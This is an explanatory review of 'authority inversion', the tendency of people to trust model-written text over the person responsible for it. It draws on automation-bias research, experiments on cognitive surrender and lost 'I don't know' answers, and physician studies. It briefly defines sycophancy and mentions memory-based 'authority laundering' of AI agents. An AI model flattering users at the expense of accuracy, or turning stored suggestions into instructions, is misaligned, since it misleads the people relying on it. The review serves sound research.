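# Authority inversion in human-AI collaboration: when generated text outranks the person responsible for it

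## What authority inversion means and what researchers call it

Authority inversion in human-AI collaboration occurs when people believe a generated text over the person responsible for it, even though the text has no better evidence behind it than that person has. The text comes from a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes prose in response to instructions. The person chose the task, supplied the facts and will answer for the result. The term "authority inversion" is not settled. Researchers in several fields have studied parts of the problem under other names, and one group of computer scientists has used the term for something close to the reverse.

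Suppose an analyst at a furniture retailer has to explain why deliveries have been late. She visits the warehouse, talks to the drivers and takes notes. The first late deliveries came in March, and in April the company moved to a new warehouse. She gives her notes to a model and asks it for a four-page report. The draft is well organised, but one sentence puts the start of the delays after the April move. A colleague remembers that she told him March and raises the contradiction at a team meeting. She repeats that it was March. The team looks at the draft, with its headings and tidy chain of cause and effect, and decides that she must have misremembered, so the report goes out under her name with the sentence unchanged.

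The model had nothing that could support April. Everything it had about these deliveries came from her.

### Being believed and being in charge

The analyst lost one kind of authority in that meeting and kept another. *Epistemic authority* is the standing to be believed on a question because others think you know better. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models and treats it as a claim to knowledge, competence or the right to advise. The paper uses a distinction from Conversation Analysis, the close study of how people talk in turns. Epistemic status is a person's right or access to know something, and epistemic stance is how certain the person sounds. The analyst had epistemic status because she had been to the warehouse, while the draft had only an epistemic stance, expressed in a flat statement with no "perhaps".

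*Decision authority* is the right to turn a statement or proposal into an action or an official record. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, uses the term in this sense and assigns authority separately for each action, so someone may have the right to recommend a step but not to approve it.

The *responsible author* is the named person who directs, signs and answers for a text, whoever or whatever produced the wording. The analyst is therefore the report's responsible author even if they typed none of its sentences. Research on writing with models is more often about the writer's share of the work. *Authorship Drift* (2026), for example, compares writers' own sense of authorship with their actual use of the model's output.

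A person can keep decision authority after losing epistemic authority. The analyst still has the right to sign, but to use it against the sentence about April she would have to overrule colleagues who think she is wrong about her own fieldwork. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* separates formal authority from effective influence for this sort of reason. It treats human approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Without those powers, the approval risks becoming ceremonial, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes she could not meaningfully control.

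The analyst can also be the reader who trusts the text over its author. She might read "April" in the draft, distrust her own memory and leave the month unchanged.

### A working test

Three conditions mark off authority inversion from ordinary reliance on a useful tool:

1. **Conflict.** The text contradicts something that the responsible author believes, has recorded or has instructed.
2. **Outcome.** People, or the software that processes the text, go by the text's version.
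3. **Evidence.** The text has no better evidence on its side than the author has.

The sentence about April meets all of them. Another line in the same report gives the total of three penalty payments. The analyst's notes list the payments as €1,200, €1,850 and €2,400 and put the total at €5,540, but the draft has €5,450. The same colleague notices the difference, the team again sides with the draft, and the analyst again gives way. This is not authority inversion, because the draft's figure has better support. Anyone can add the three payments and see that the analyst swapped two digits. The team would have been right to accept the same correction from an intern or a calculator.

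The most important condition concerns the evidence people had when they decided, not who later turned out to be right. If a drivers' log came to light a month later and showed that the delays did start in April, the team would have been lucky, but its decision in the meeting would still have been an inversion. This distinguishes inversion from *overreliance*, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. If the colleague had brought the log to the meeting, the draft would have had outside evidence to support it, and the case would not be an inversion.

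The case is harder when the model has a good record. Suppose the team knew that this model had been right in nine out of ten past disagreements with an analyst's notes about a date. That record would be indirect evidence for April, while good prose and confident wording would not be evidence at all. In practice, people rarely have a record for the exact kind of question in front of them, and they can easily rely instead on a general impression that the model is usually right.

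### Automation bias and its relatives

The worry is older than language models. It first took shape around machines that ran chemical plants and flew aircraft.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine process control and left a human operator to watch for trouble. Designers had installed the computer because it could do the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well. Bainbridge thought this close to hopeless. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced by the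 time the alarm sounds. Bainbridge also asked whose decision should count when operator and computer disagree, if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, and concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

The analyst has one advantage over that operator, because the model in the example worked from four or five pages of notes that the team could have read. Bainbridge's computer could consider more dimensions, and do so faster, than any person could follow, and an operator who disagreed with it might have no way to find where their conclusions diverged.

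*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. The term comes from 1990s aviation research. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, the psychologist Linda Skitka divided the resulting errors into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

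One of the experiments in the report comes close to the three-part test. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. On six occasions, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted. These students followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions. Only one student never followed it, and 23.1% followed it all six times.

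When the two sources conflicted, the aid prevailed, even though the students knew the gauge was more reliable. They even underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when 94% were. The count doesn't show whether they saw the gauge and disbelieved it or were too busy with the joystick to look. Skitka ran further studies to separate these explanations, using written scenarios that made both sources equally visible.

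The aid also improved overall performance, with students who had it responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. That makes the bias hard to train away, because following the aid usually helps and does harm only when the aid and the instruments disagree. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this literature, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the concept to present-day AI, and to whole organisations as well as single users.

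Automation bias describes most of what happened in the analyst's meeting, but it doesn't account for the analyst herself, whose name was on the report and who would be blamed for its errors. In the flight simulator, the overruled source was a gauge, which has no such responsibility.

The writer Clay Shirky, who approached the subject from journalism, introduced the term *algorithmic authority* in a 2009 blog post based on a talk at Yale, as *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* recounts. He was describing systems such as Google's search ranking and Wikipedia, which draw on sources that nobody has fully vetted and publish the result with no person to say "Trust this because you trust me." P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reprints his account of how such a process gains authority. At first it is only a tool that combines unvetted sources without a manager's sign-off. It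 gives good results, and individuals come to trust it. Once they notice that the people around them trust it too, the group accepts looking something up there as having answered the question. *Authority* (Gregorio, 2009) quoted a line describing authority as "a social agreement, not a culturally independent fact."

The last step fits the meeting well, because each team member may have privately doubted the draft but knew that everyone else in the room used the same model every day. One large difference from Shirky's cases is that a person was responsible for this result, and the team passed her over.

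Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. People tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, and they resist automated advice more on medical and moral questions than on routine ones. Aversion is also stronger when the alternative is their own judgement or that of someone they know than when it is a stranger's. If that holds for written reports, the analyst's colleagues should be less likely to side with the draft than a client who has never met her. The findings are mixed, though, and in some experiments people prefer the algorithm's advice, which researchers call *algorithm appreciation*, so people may not always side with generated text.

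### Newer names

Research on language models has added new terms, most of them from 2026. The psychologists Shaw and Nave (2026) named *cognitive surrender* in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing essays with a model's suggestions on screen, introduced *reactive writing*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) traces *authority projection*, among other patterns, in real conversations with a chatbot. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, identified *authority collapse* in AI agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks and often keep a memory between tasks.

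| Name | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Following a model's output when it is wrong | Cases where the text is right by luck; whose word it displaced |
| Cognitive surrender (Shaw and Nave) | Adopting a model's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny | Disputes between people; the user may have had no contrary view to give up |
| Reactive writing (*Reactive Writers*) | Starting from a judgement of the model's suggestions instead of one's own ideas | Open conflict; the writer may agree with every suggestion |
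| Authority projection (*Who's in Charge?*) | Treating the model as a superior, for instance an expert or a master | Colleagues and other readers; whether any particular claim prevailed |
| Authority collapse (Zhan and colleagues) | Stored memory that keeps a claim but loses who made it, so that a suggestion can later count as an instruction | Human belief; the failure needs no reader at all |
| Authority laundering (Zhan and colleagues) | Deliberate use of authority collapse by an attacker | Accidents |

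None of these requires a named person who knows better and is overruled anyway, which is the reason to keep a separate phrase, even an unsettled one.

### The same phrase for a different failure

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, May 2026) uses the phrase for a different problem. The paper studies models that combine sensor readings with users' statements. For example, a smartwatch's motion data may indicate that the wearer is walking while the wearer reports sitting at a desk. The paper defines authority inversion as a model systematically selecting the user's answer over the correct answer that the sensor supports, when given both sources. This is the opposite of the problem in the analyst's meeting, where people trusted her too little.

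The researchers tested four models on 576 such conflicts, drawn from activity recognition, smart-home sensing and health assessment. When the sensor data for activity recognition was given as raw numbers, the models agreed with the user in 88.8% to 100% of cases. The bias weakened as the readings became easier to interpret as language. Larger models did no better, but the largest had 35 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), so this may not apply to the much bigger systems that leading companies run.

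Zhang and colleagues explain this geometrically. They treat the model's internal state just before it answers as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions. The model gives each possible answer *k* the score √*d* (*w*ₖ · *û*) + *b*ₖ, where *û* is the direction of the arrow, *w*ₖ is a fixed vector for that answer and *b*ₖ is a constant. The arrow's length doesn't affect the score, so new information can change the answer only by turning the arrow in a direction that separates one answer from another. They found that numerical readings moved the state almost entirely in directions that made no difference to the choice. Pushing the state in the direction given by their theory flipped 80.2% of the wrong decisions, while random pushes flipped fewer than 0.4%.

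A correction based on this idea raised accuracy in activity recognition from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. The correction seems to have reduced the user's influence on the answer without giving the sensor data much influence.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish their finding from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In most research on sycophancy, both sides of the disagreement are in ordinary language, whereas here one side is a row of numbers that the model can barely use. Their finding most resembles the analyst's case in that a fluent sentence outweighed better evidence in both. It differs in that Zhang and colleagues measure inversion against the priority order a system's designer intended, and they accept that in some applications the user's own report should come first.

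## Why people accept a model's answer over their own judgement

Suppose the analyst's colleague had settled the matter alone, before the meeting. He reads in the draft that the delays began after the April move. The sentence is clear and sounds certain, and the paragraph around it gives a step-by-step argument linking the move to the delays. He knows the model has produced good reports before. The analyst's notes are in a folder he would have to find. So he takes April as the answer.

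Researchers have proposed each of these features as a reason people defer to models. Experiments leave little doubt that people follow wrong answers, sometimes giving up right answers they would have reached alone. There is much less evidence about which reason matters most.

### From reading to adoption

A reader who can't check a claim has to judge it partly by how it sounds. With people this works to some degree, because an unsure person often hesitates or hedges. Model prose offers fewer such clues. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that a model's false answers are often indistinguishable from its correct ones in tone and fluency. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with research in which people went by how confident a witness seemed, even when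 the testimony contained contradictions.

Fluent, confident wording therefore plausibly makes people more likely to defer to a model, but researchers have rarely tested its effect separately. Shaw and Nave name fluent and confident output as a cause of cognitive surrender, but did not vary wording or tone in their experiments. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but identifies no study that tested this directly.

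People may accept a model's answer more because they believe it knows more than they do than because of how the answer is worded. According to Lack and colleagues, a reader can weigh a source's answer alongside other evidence or let the answer replace that weighing, as many patients do with a doctor's advice. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski calls the second approach pre-emption, and it is reasonable when the source is better placed to know. Lack and colleagues think people now extend it to models without good grounds. They cite a study in which an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participating clinicians concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

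That thought would be a mistake in the analyst's case, because the model's information came from her. Lack and colleagues call a related mistake the fallacy of composition, in which people see a system do one narrow task well and infer that it is good at neighbouring ones. The team had seen the model organise notes well, which is a different skill from knowing when a lorry arrived.

People also accept a model's answer because reading it takes seconds, while confirming it may take an hour or be impossible. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Even easy checks are rare. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked through to a source from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results.

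### Does displayed reasoning make people defer?

Many models generate intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before their final answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes this trace from the version users see, which may be a summary or a diagram. Neither the trace nor the version users see reliably records the computation that produced the answer.

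Lack and colleagues make the fullest case that displayed reasoning contributes to deference, though they ran no experiment of their own. Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which resemble a person thinking aloud and make the system seem capable of judgement. This makes it conceivable to hand judgement over, but doesn't explain why anyone would. People defer to those they consider better informed or more able, and decades of publicity about superhuman machines have encouraged them to see AI that way. Lack and colleagues therefore call human-likeness the "vehicle" of deference and perceived superiority its driver. They say explicitly that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference, but they still want users discouraged from asking models for reasons.

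Two experiments are relevant to the argument, but neither gives its simple form much support. Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. One group saw only the answer, while others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

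| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, although the abstract says that they increase acceptance regardless of correctness. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. Each group of 25 people made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of four or even seven points could easily be due to chance.

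Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with professionals in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help, with a model's diagnosis, with its five most likely diagnoses, or with its diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, their answer matched the model's in 30.4% of cases, almost the same as the 30.6% among radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Among those who saw the list of five, the answer matched the model's top choice in 80.0% of such cases.

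Some of the benefit came from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong, the advantage of displayed reasoning was no longer significant. The set also contained few wrong diagnoses, so the match between 30.4% and 30.6% is less exact than it looks. Still, if reasoning traces strongly encouraged people to accept errors, these two experiments should show some sign of it, and they don't. A knowledgeable reader can be impressed by a trace but can also find faults in it.

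### How researchers measure deference

The simplest measure is the *follow rate*, the share of cases in which people adopt the advice. The rate for wrong advice is more informative, because people who agree with right advice may already have known the answer. The rate also depends on which cases researchers count. Suppose 100 people can consult a model that gives a wrong answer. If 50 consult it and 40 of them end up with its answer, the follow rate is 80% among those who consulted it and 40% overall. If 30 of those 40 already had that answer in mind, the model changed only ten answers.

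In a stricter design, researchers ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice. They can then identify cases in which someone started with the right answer and switched after seeing wrong advice. These cases are the closest to that of the analyst who reads "April" and stops trusting her own memory.

For numerical estimates, psychologists use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far someone moves towards an adviser:

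weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a manager guesses that 100 deliveries were late, a model estimates 160, and the manager settles on 145. She has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 45/60 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it, and 0.5 that she gave it the same weight as her own guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites older research finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, which would have put the manager at 120.

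The formula gives the same result whether deference was good or bad. If 150 deliveries were late, the manager was wise to change her estimate, and if 105 were late she was not, but the weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. Palod and colleagues mention this objection, which comes from earlier work on reliance. The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can't be used for questions without numerical answers, such as what illness a patient has. The main experiments on language models have used follow rates and accuracy instead.

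### Cognitive surrender in the laboratory

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in the pooled analysis, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. They think of a model as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person uses the model to aid deliberation, much like a calculator, from cognitive surrender, in which the person stops deliberating.

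Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In most trials, participants could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o and ask it anything. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer to the puzzle on the screen or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants could then type any answer they liked.

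The first experiment compared 121 people who had no assistant with 238 who did. Those with access opened the chat in just over half the trials. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they noticed only some of the errors.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2, no time limit (regular users) | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
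| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle (regular users) | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The table gives the share of puzzles people solved. For the second experiment, the assistant columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice. In the first experiment, access to a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a faulty one lowered it by 14 (the abstract rounds this to 15).

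The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of lost judgement than the follow rate of 79.8%. The assistant's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, so some people who "followed" it would have given the same answer alone. The drop means that almost a third of the right answers people would have given without the assistant were lost when it was available and wrong, even though nobody had to open the chat.

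People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average against 65.3% for those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. This matters because someone who has absorbed a model's error may then sincerely defend it as their own view.

#### Time pressure, rewards and personal traits

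A 30-second limit made everyone less accurate, with or without the assistant. It most clearly affected people who rejected a wrong answer and then had to find the right one themselves. Most of them normally succeeded, but fewer than half did under the time limit. The limit did not reliably make people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

Rewards and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the others, but still accepted well over half. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money, which may have made participants try harder, from that of the feedback, which may have taught them that the assistant could be wrong.

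Reliance on the assistant also varied with personal traits. Shaw and Nave used an odds ratio to measure how much each person's accuracy depended on whether the assistant was right. The ratio was 2.81 times as large for people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI. It was smaller for people who enjoy effortful thinking (0.83 times) and for those who did better on a short intelligence test (0.69 times). The result for trust fits Lack and colleagues' view that perceived superiority drives deference, but it is only a correlation. Participants also rated their trust after the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant could have affected their ratings.

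When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer in 73.2% of cases across all three experiments, which Shaw and Nave classed as cognitive surrender. In another 19.7% they rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong. The data don't fully support the label "surrender", because it covers participants who read the explanation carefully, tried to check it and were persuaded, as well as those who copied the number without reading the puzzle. The experiments clearly show that people accepted wrong answers, but how much thought they gave to them is an inference.

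### Giving up "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, everyone had to solve a puzzle. In ordinary work, a person can say they don't know, and the analyst's team could have left the start date open until somebody checked. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether a model's answer makes people less willing to say they don't know.

The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some could ask a model, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically. The researchers counted even a tentative "green?" as an answer.

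| Experiment | Money at stake | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 1b | No | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 2 | No | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 3 | No | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 4 (answer shown automatically) | No | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 4 (answer shown automatically) | Yes | 0.39 | 0.07 |

In every comparison, access to the model removed most of the "don't know" answers. The figures are shares of all six questions. Experiment 1b repeated 1a with stored answers because the live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. Without AI, the rate of "don't know" answers was unusually low in experiment 2, where participants also had to rate their confidence after each question. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged people to guess, and dropped it from the later experiments.

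The answers that replaced the blanks were mostly wrong. Without money at stake, people who had no model got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with one got 9.2%. That is a drop of about two thirds, whereas the number of right answers should have stayed about the same if the model had only led people to guess where they would otherwise have left a blank. Average confidence, which the researchers measured only in experiment 2, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 without money at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

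The stakes were small. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". At those rates, answering pays only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The results did not support the second prediction. In the third experiment, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by nine points without AI and by six points with it, and the difference was not significant. People with money at stake also asked the model less often, 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27, and answered more questions correctly.

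Even so, following the model lost people money. In the third experiment, people who had the model and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and so got 76% wrong. On those averages, they lost about 36 cents over six questions. People without the model lost about 3 cents.

#### The unreliable model

Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that would fail, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. It answered these questions incorrectly almost every time because the text that models learn from rarely includes fine visual details of films. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got Monica's car wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone using a leading model would have done much better on this quiz, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects people's answers in general.

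Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that was almost always wrong. They argue that sensible reliance on a good tool therefore can't explain the result. If a model is usually right, someone who stops saying "I don't know" and uses its answer may be acting sensibly, and an experiment can't easily tell this from blind trust.

The evidence is convincing about the outcome but less so about the participants' reasoning. They never saw the model's name and could judge it only by its answers and their experience with other AI tools. Someone whose usual chatbot is good at film trivia had some reason to expect the same here. Whether it is rational to follow a usually correct model is a separate question. The experiments do show that people couldn't tell from the answers that this model was guessing. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears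 to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

### Does expertise protect?

How people handle puzzles and film trivia may be a poor guide to how they behave in their own field. Few people have a reputation to protect in film trivia. Participants' average confidence was below 30 out of 100, so most had only a hunch to give up. A professional with years of training has more reason to stick with their own judgement, and may also know where models tend to go wrong.

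Medicine is a good place to test this because researchers can give many trained people the same cases and score their answers. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

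Those with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That average includes the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so its age affects how often physicians would meet such errors more than how they respond to them. (In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who also saw warnings about the model's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.)

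The 2025 trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice abandoned correct diagnoses or only missed the help that good advice gave the others. It also can't show how much the training protected the physicians, because all of them had received it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closer to measuring how often physicians abandon a correct answer after seeing a model's wrong one. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answers with the sources it cited and could change their own. With the model's help, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 31 times and abandoned it 17 times.

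These experts were selective about deferring to a model. They gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the model contradicted it, and they switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong.

Citations seem to have made much of the difference. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A physician already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously. And if a source really did support the model's answer, the physician had some outside evidence for switching to it, which makes the case less clearly an inversion than the analyst's.

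Experience seems to reduce deference but not eliminate it. In an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On wrong suggestions, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still lost almost half of their correct ratings. The suggestions were categories on a scale, which is some evidence that a good record can produce strong deference with little or no fluent prose. Lack and colleagues also cite dermatology experiments with explanations written by language models, in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people.

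These studies answer much of the objection about trivia, because the physicians worked on the kind of problem they had trained for. But they had the same written cases as the model, whereas the analyst had been to the warehouse and had first-hand knowledge that the model lacked. Someone with that knowledge may be harder to sway than someone interpreting a case on paper. Her colleagues, who had not seen the warehouse themselves, had to choose between her account and the model's answer, and none of these experiments put people in that position.

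## How drafting with a model changes what the author says

In those experiments, people faced a question that already had an answer, and many of them could compare the model's answer with their own. Writing a report or an essay is different, because authors often work out what they think as they write. If a model supplies sentences at that stage, the author may not yet have a view to compare them with.

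Suppose the analyst's notes also record the drivers' opinion that the new warehouse may have made the delays worse. The model could change her wording by turning "late lorries" into "fulfilment disruption". It could change her meaning by stating that the new warehouse caused the delays. If she read that sentence often enough while tidying the draft, she might come to believe it without learning anything new. Researchers can detect a change of wording by comparing two texts. To detect a change of meaning, they also need to know what the author meant, and to detect a change of belief, they have to ask her, ideally before and after drafting.

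### Judging suggestions instead of forming ideas

In classic accounts of writing, the writer reads the task, searches her memory for something to say and then puts it into words. *Reactive Writers* describes a sequence that instead starts when a suggestion appears at the cursor. The researchers asked 19 people to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that offered a continuation whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds. Straight afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session, pausing at important moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

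Writers often use such a pause to plan the next sentence. Here, the model showed them a finished sentence during the pause, and they read it instead. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. Participants then checked whether they agreed with the sentence, which took less effort than forming their own view. The standard for agreement could be low. One participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

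After accepting a suggested sentence, writers often shortened it, swapped a word or added a story from their own life. Some of these edits changed the claim. One person deleted "overall" from a sentence saying social media was good for society overall, because they were unsure that the good outweighed the bad. More often, writers kept the suggested idea and used the personal story to support it. Even rejected suggestions could influence an essay, since two participants wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disliked.

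The writers still felt in control because they could refuse or change anything. One admitted moving away from a neutral position but didn't mind, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". Writers could take text back, but this only let them filter the ideas in front of them, not recover an idea they might have had if the pause had lasted longer.

Some participants also checked less as they went on. One thought the assistant's sentences read like the work of somebody who had researched the subject, and later began accepting them without reading to the end. This is direct testimony that polished wording can lead a writer to trust the text, though it comes from only one person. Three of the 19 participants found the assistant mainly intrusive, including a trained writer who typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing.

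The researchers then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 writing sessions from a 2023 experiment on the same question. People wrote alone in 462 of the sessions, and in the rest they had an assistant that argued for or against social media. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that judging its text used up much of the time they saved on composing. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, which would raise a 20% chance to about 50%. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise a 20% chance to about 29%.

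Part of this association may exist because writers' topics shaped the suggestions they saw. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so somebody already writing about bullying would have seen more suggestions about bullying. The differences between the groups are better evidence of the assistant's influence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

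The model in the interview study was based on GPT-3, which is several generations old, and the researchers had prompted it to take a side so its influence would be easier to see. Current models write better prose, which may make their suggestions easier to accept, but an ordinary assistant may not push one position so consistently. Because the interviews took place right after the writing, they can't show whether people later remember a suggested idea as their own.

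### Wording that feels like the author's own

People can edit a model's draft back towards their own style, but only partly. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people doing writing tasks where they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Participants did some tasks alone. For others, they listed the details to include, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft, and they edited it for at least two minutes.

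The researchers scored how alike the texts were using a program designed to recognise authors by their style. Editing brought the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participant's unaided writing, but the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to model-written text than to the participant's own. Yet participants rated the edited drafts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone.

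The participants may have been right, since the program could be picking up features that writers don't consider part of their style. They also did different tasks with and without the model, so the study might be comparing wedding vows with an apology, which probably makes the measured gap too large.

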